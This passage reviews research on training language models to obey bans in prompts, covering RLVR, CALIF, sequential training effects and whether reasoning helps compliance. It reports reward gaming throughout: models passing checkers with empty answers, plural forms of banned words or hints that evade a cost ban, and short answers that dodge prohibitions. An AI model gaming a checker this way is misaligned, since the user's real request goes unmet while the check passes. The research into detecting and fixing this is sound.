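Pyatkin and colleagues describe the second reward's instruction-following scores as slightly lower, but on IFBench the second reward lost about three-quarters of the gain. Shorter training may explain some of that loss, since the last row comes from 1,100 steps and their runs typically took about 2,000.

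Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, needs no judge. It starts from the probability of an answer given both the request and the ban, which Bayes' rule divides into two parts:

$$\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request, ban})=\log p(\text{ban}\mid\text{answer, request})+\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})+\text{constant}$$

Ordinary RLVR uses the checker as a proxy for whether an answer obeys the ban, but does not account for how well the answer suits the request. Simply rewarding suitability led models to repeat predictable phrases, so CALIF sets a target range for it instead.

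For the picnic prompt, the starting model would write one answer with the ban and another without it. CALIF calculates how likely each answer is as a response to "Describe a picnic" alone, averaged over its tokens. These two values are the ends of the range. A passing answer inside the range earns a small bonus, a passing answer below it earns only the checker's reward, and any answer above it earns nothing.

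Averaged over the five models, CALIF raised the IFBench score from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59. Its gain was about 43% of ordinary RLVR's, but it avoided RLVR's loss of quality. Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary RLVR did so in 14.

On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with ordinary RLVR. The two methods succeeded on different prompts, and CALIF may have solved mainly the easier ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the quality loss with ordinary RLVR is avoidable.

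These remedies discourage empty answers, but they do little to stop a model from writing "baskets" when "basket" is banned. A good description of picnic baskets deserves a high quality score, and CALIF may even favour it because baskets are so typical of picnics. Guo and colleagues' judge might reject the description, but only if the judge treats the plural as a violation. Fixing the checker is more direct. If "basket" is banned in any form, the reward should come from a search that covers the plural.

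A reward for obeying a ban on a topic still needs a language model as judge. *VerIF* (2025) checks length, format and keywords with code, and everything else with a language model. Any errors in that model's verdicts carry over into training. For example, if a prompt bans any mention of cost and the judge overlooks hints, RLVR will reward a model that avoids "€90 a night" but calls the hotel "a splurge".

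### Training changes what the model can learn next

RLVR learns only from answers the model itself writes, so one round of training can affect the next. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, an August 2026 study by Shaohang Wei and colleagues, examined this by training models on maths and on IFTrain's constraints, separately and in sequence. It measured pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, and best@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

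After maths training, Qwen3-8B-Base's pass@1 on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but its best@32 fell by 9.8. The model succeeded more often on average, but it failed all 32 attempts on more prompts. If those prompts contained bans, later RLVR would have no successful answers to reward. The study doesn't report results for bans separately, so we can't tell whether the model stopped solving prompts that contained them.

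Constraint training had a different effect on maths. The models shifted from solving problems step by step to answering straight away, and their best@k scores on competition problems fell. The change was greatest at the first token, where "Answer" became the most likely opening. The starting models had given the new top token an average probability of only 1.9% or 0.4%, depending on the model.

When Wei and colleagues forced the constraint-trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening, best@32 rose again for both model families, so the models had not simply lost the ability to solve the problems. A checker that tests only constraints does not reward working through a problem, and a short, direct answer has fewer chances to break a prohibition. This could explain the shift, but testing it would require separate training runs for prohibitions and requirements.

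The order of training also mattered. When maths training followed constraint training, the share of prompts that drew both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. As in the table of advantages, the model could learn almost nothing from the other groups, whose answers were all right or all wrong. Each training setup had only one run, so the exact figures might differ in another.

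On MathIF, which adds constraints to maths problems, constraint training raised compliance from 25.0% to 43.1%, but the share of answers that were both compliant and correct rose only from 9.4% to 14.8%.

### Does reasoning help a model obey a ban?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them check their wording against a ban or distract them from it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to think step by step about the constraints before answering. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

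The study doesn't score prohibitions separately, but three of its detailed examples, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, involve them:

| Prohibition | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words after a closing phone number | Broken | Obeyed | Reasoning led the model to leave off the final full stop |
| No commas in an advertisement | Obeyed | Broken | The model repeated an extra sentence of the prompt, which contained a comma |
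| No commas in an Italian haiku | Obeyed | Broken | The commas were in the reasoning, and the haiku had none |

The haiku verdict is a false violation, since the user asked for a poem without commas and got one. If the scoring always included the reasoning, almost every response to a comma ban would fail, because reasoning usually contains many commas. Claude's small overall loss suggests that the reasoning wasn't always scored. But scoring it some of the time could explain part of the losses, and it would affect bans on commas, capital letters and other languages much more than most requirements.

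Li and colleagues also found that models usually paid less attention to the constraints while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. They suggest that this explains some of the failures. However, attention weights always add up to one, so adding several hundred tokens of reasoning leaves less attention for each token of the prompt. Some of the drop in attention would occur even if the reasoning helped.

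On IFEval, 11 of 14 models scored higher when they could review and revise their reasoning and answer than with reasoning alone. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without any reasoning. Such a review suits prohibitions in principle, because a finished answer contains everything the model has to check.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, also found that asking for reasoning lowered scores, and noticed that the models mostly paraphrased the instructions. They then used GRPO to train better reasoning, with rewards from both code and a judge. They kept a prompt for an update only if at least one answer with reasoning did as well as the weakest answer without it. To limit reward exploitation, they also trained the model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

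The table shows results for two tuned Qwen2.5 models. The average covers seven benchmarks, including the four shown.

| Model and method | IFEval | FollowBench | ComplexBench | CFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no reasoning | 45.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.5B, asked to reason | 28.7% | 29.3% | 32.9% | 22.0% | 38.8% |
| 1.5B, trained to reason | 44.9% | 59.8% | 63.9% | 53.7% | 62.4% |
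| 7B, no reasoning | 72.8% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| 7B, asked to reason | 69.5% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| 7B, trained to reason | 70.1% | 75.3% | 77.4% | 65.0% | 73.4% |

The two studies agree that asking an ordinary model to reason usually makes it follow instructions less well, and Qin and colleagues show that training can reverse much of the loss. The trained 1.5B model improved greatly on the suites that use a judge, but neither it nor the 7B model quite regained its original IFEval score. Qin and colleagues based their training data on CFBench's constraint categories and ComplexBench's ways of combining instructions, so some of those gains come from familiar types of task. On IFBench, the 7B model's average score rose only from 30.8% to 32.1%.

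After RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues' base models, which learned to reason before answering, also beat the tuned models on IFBench by 2 to 10 points. But they could write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, and they were trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Better compliance didn't make them good assistants. The Qwen base model scored 53.7% on IFBench but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

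None of these studies shows how reasoning affects compliance with bans as a group. The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues comes closest. In it, gpt-oss-20b broke far fewer word bans with reasoning switched on, though the repetition penalty may have contributed to the drop.
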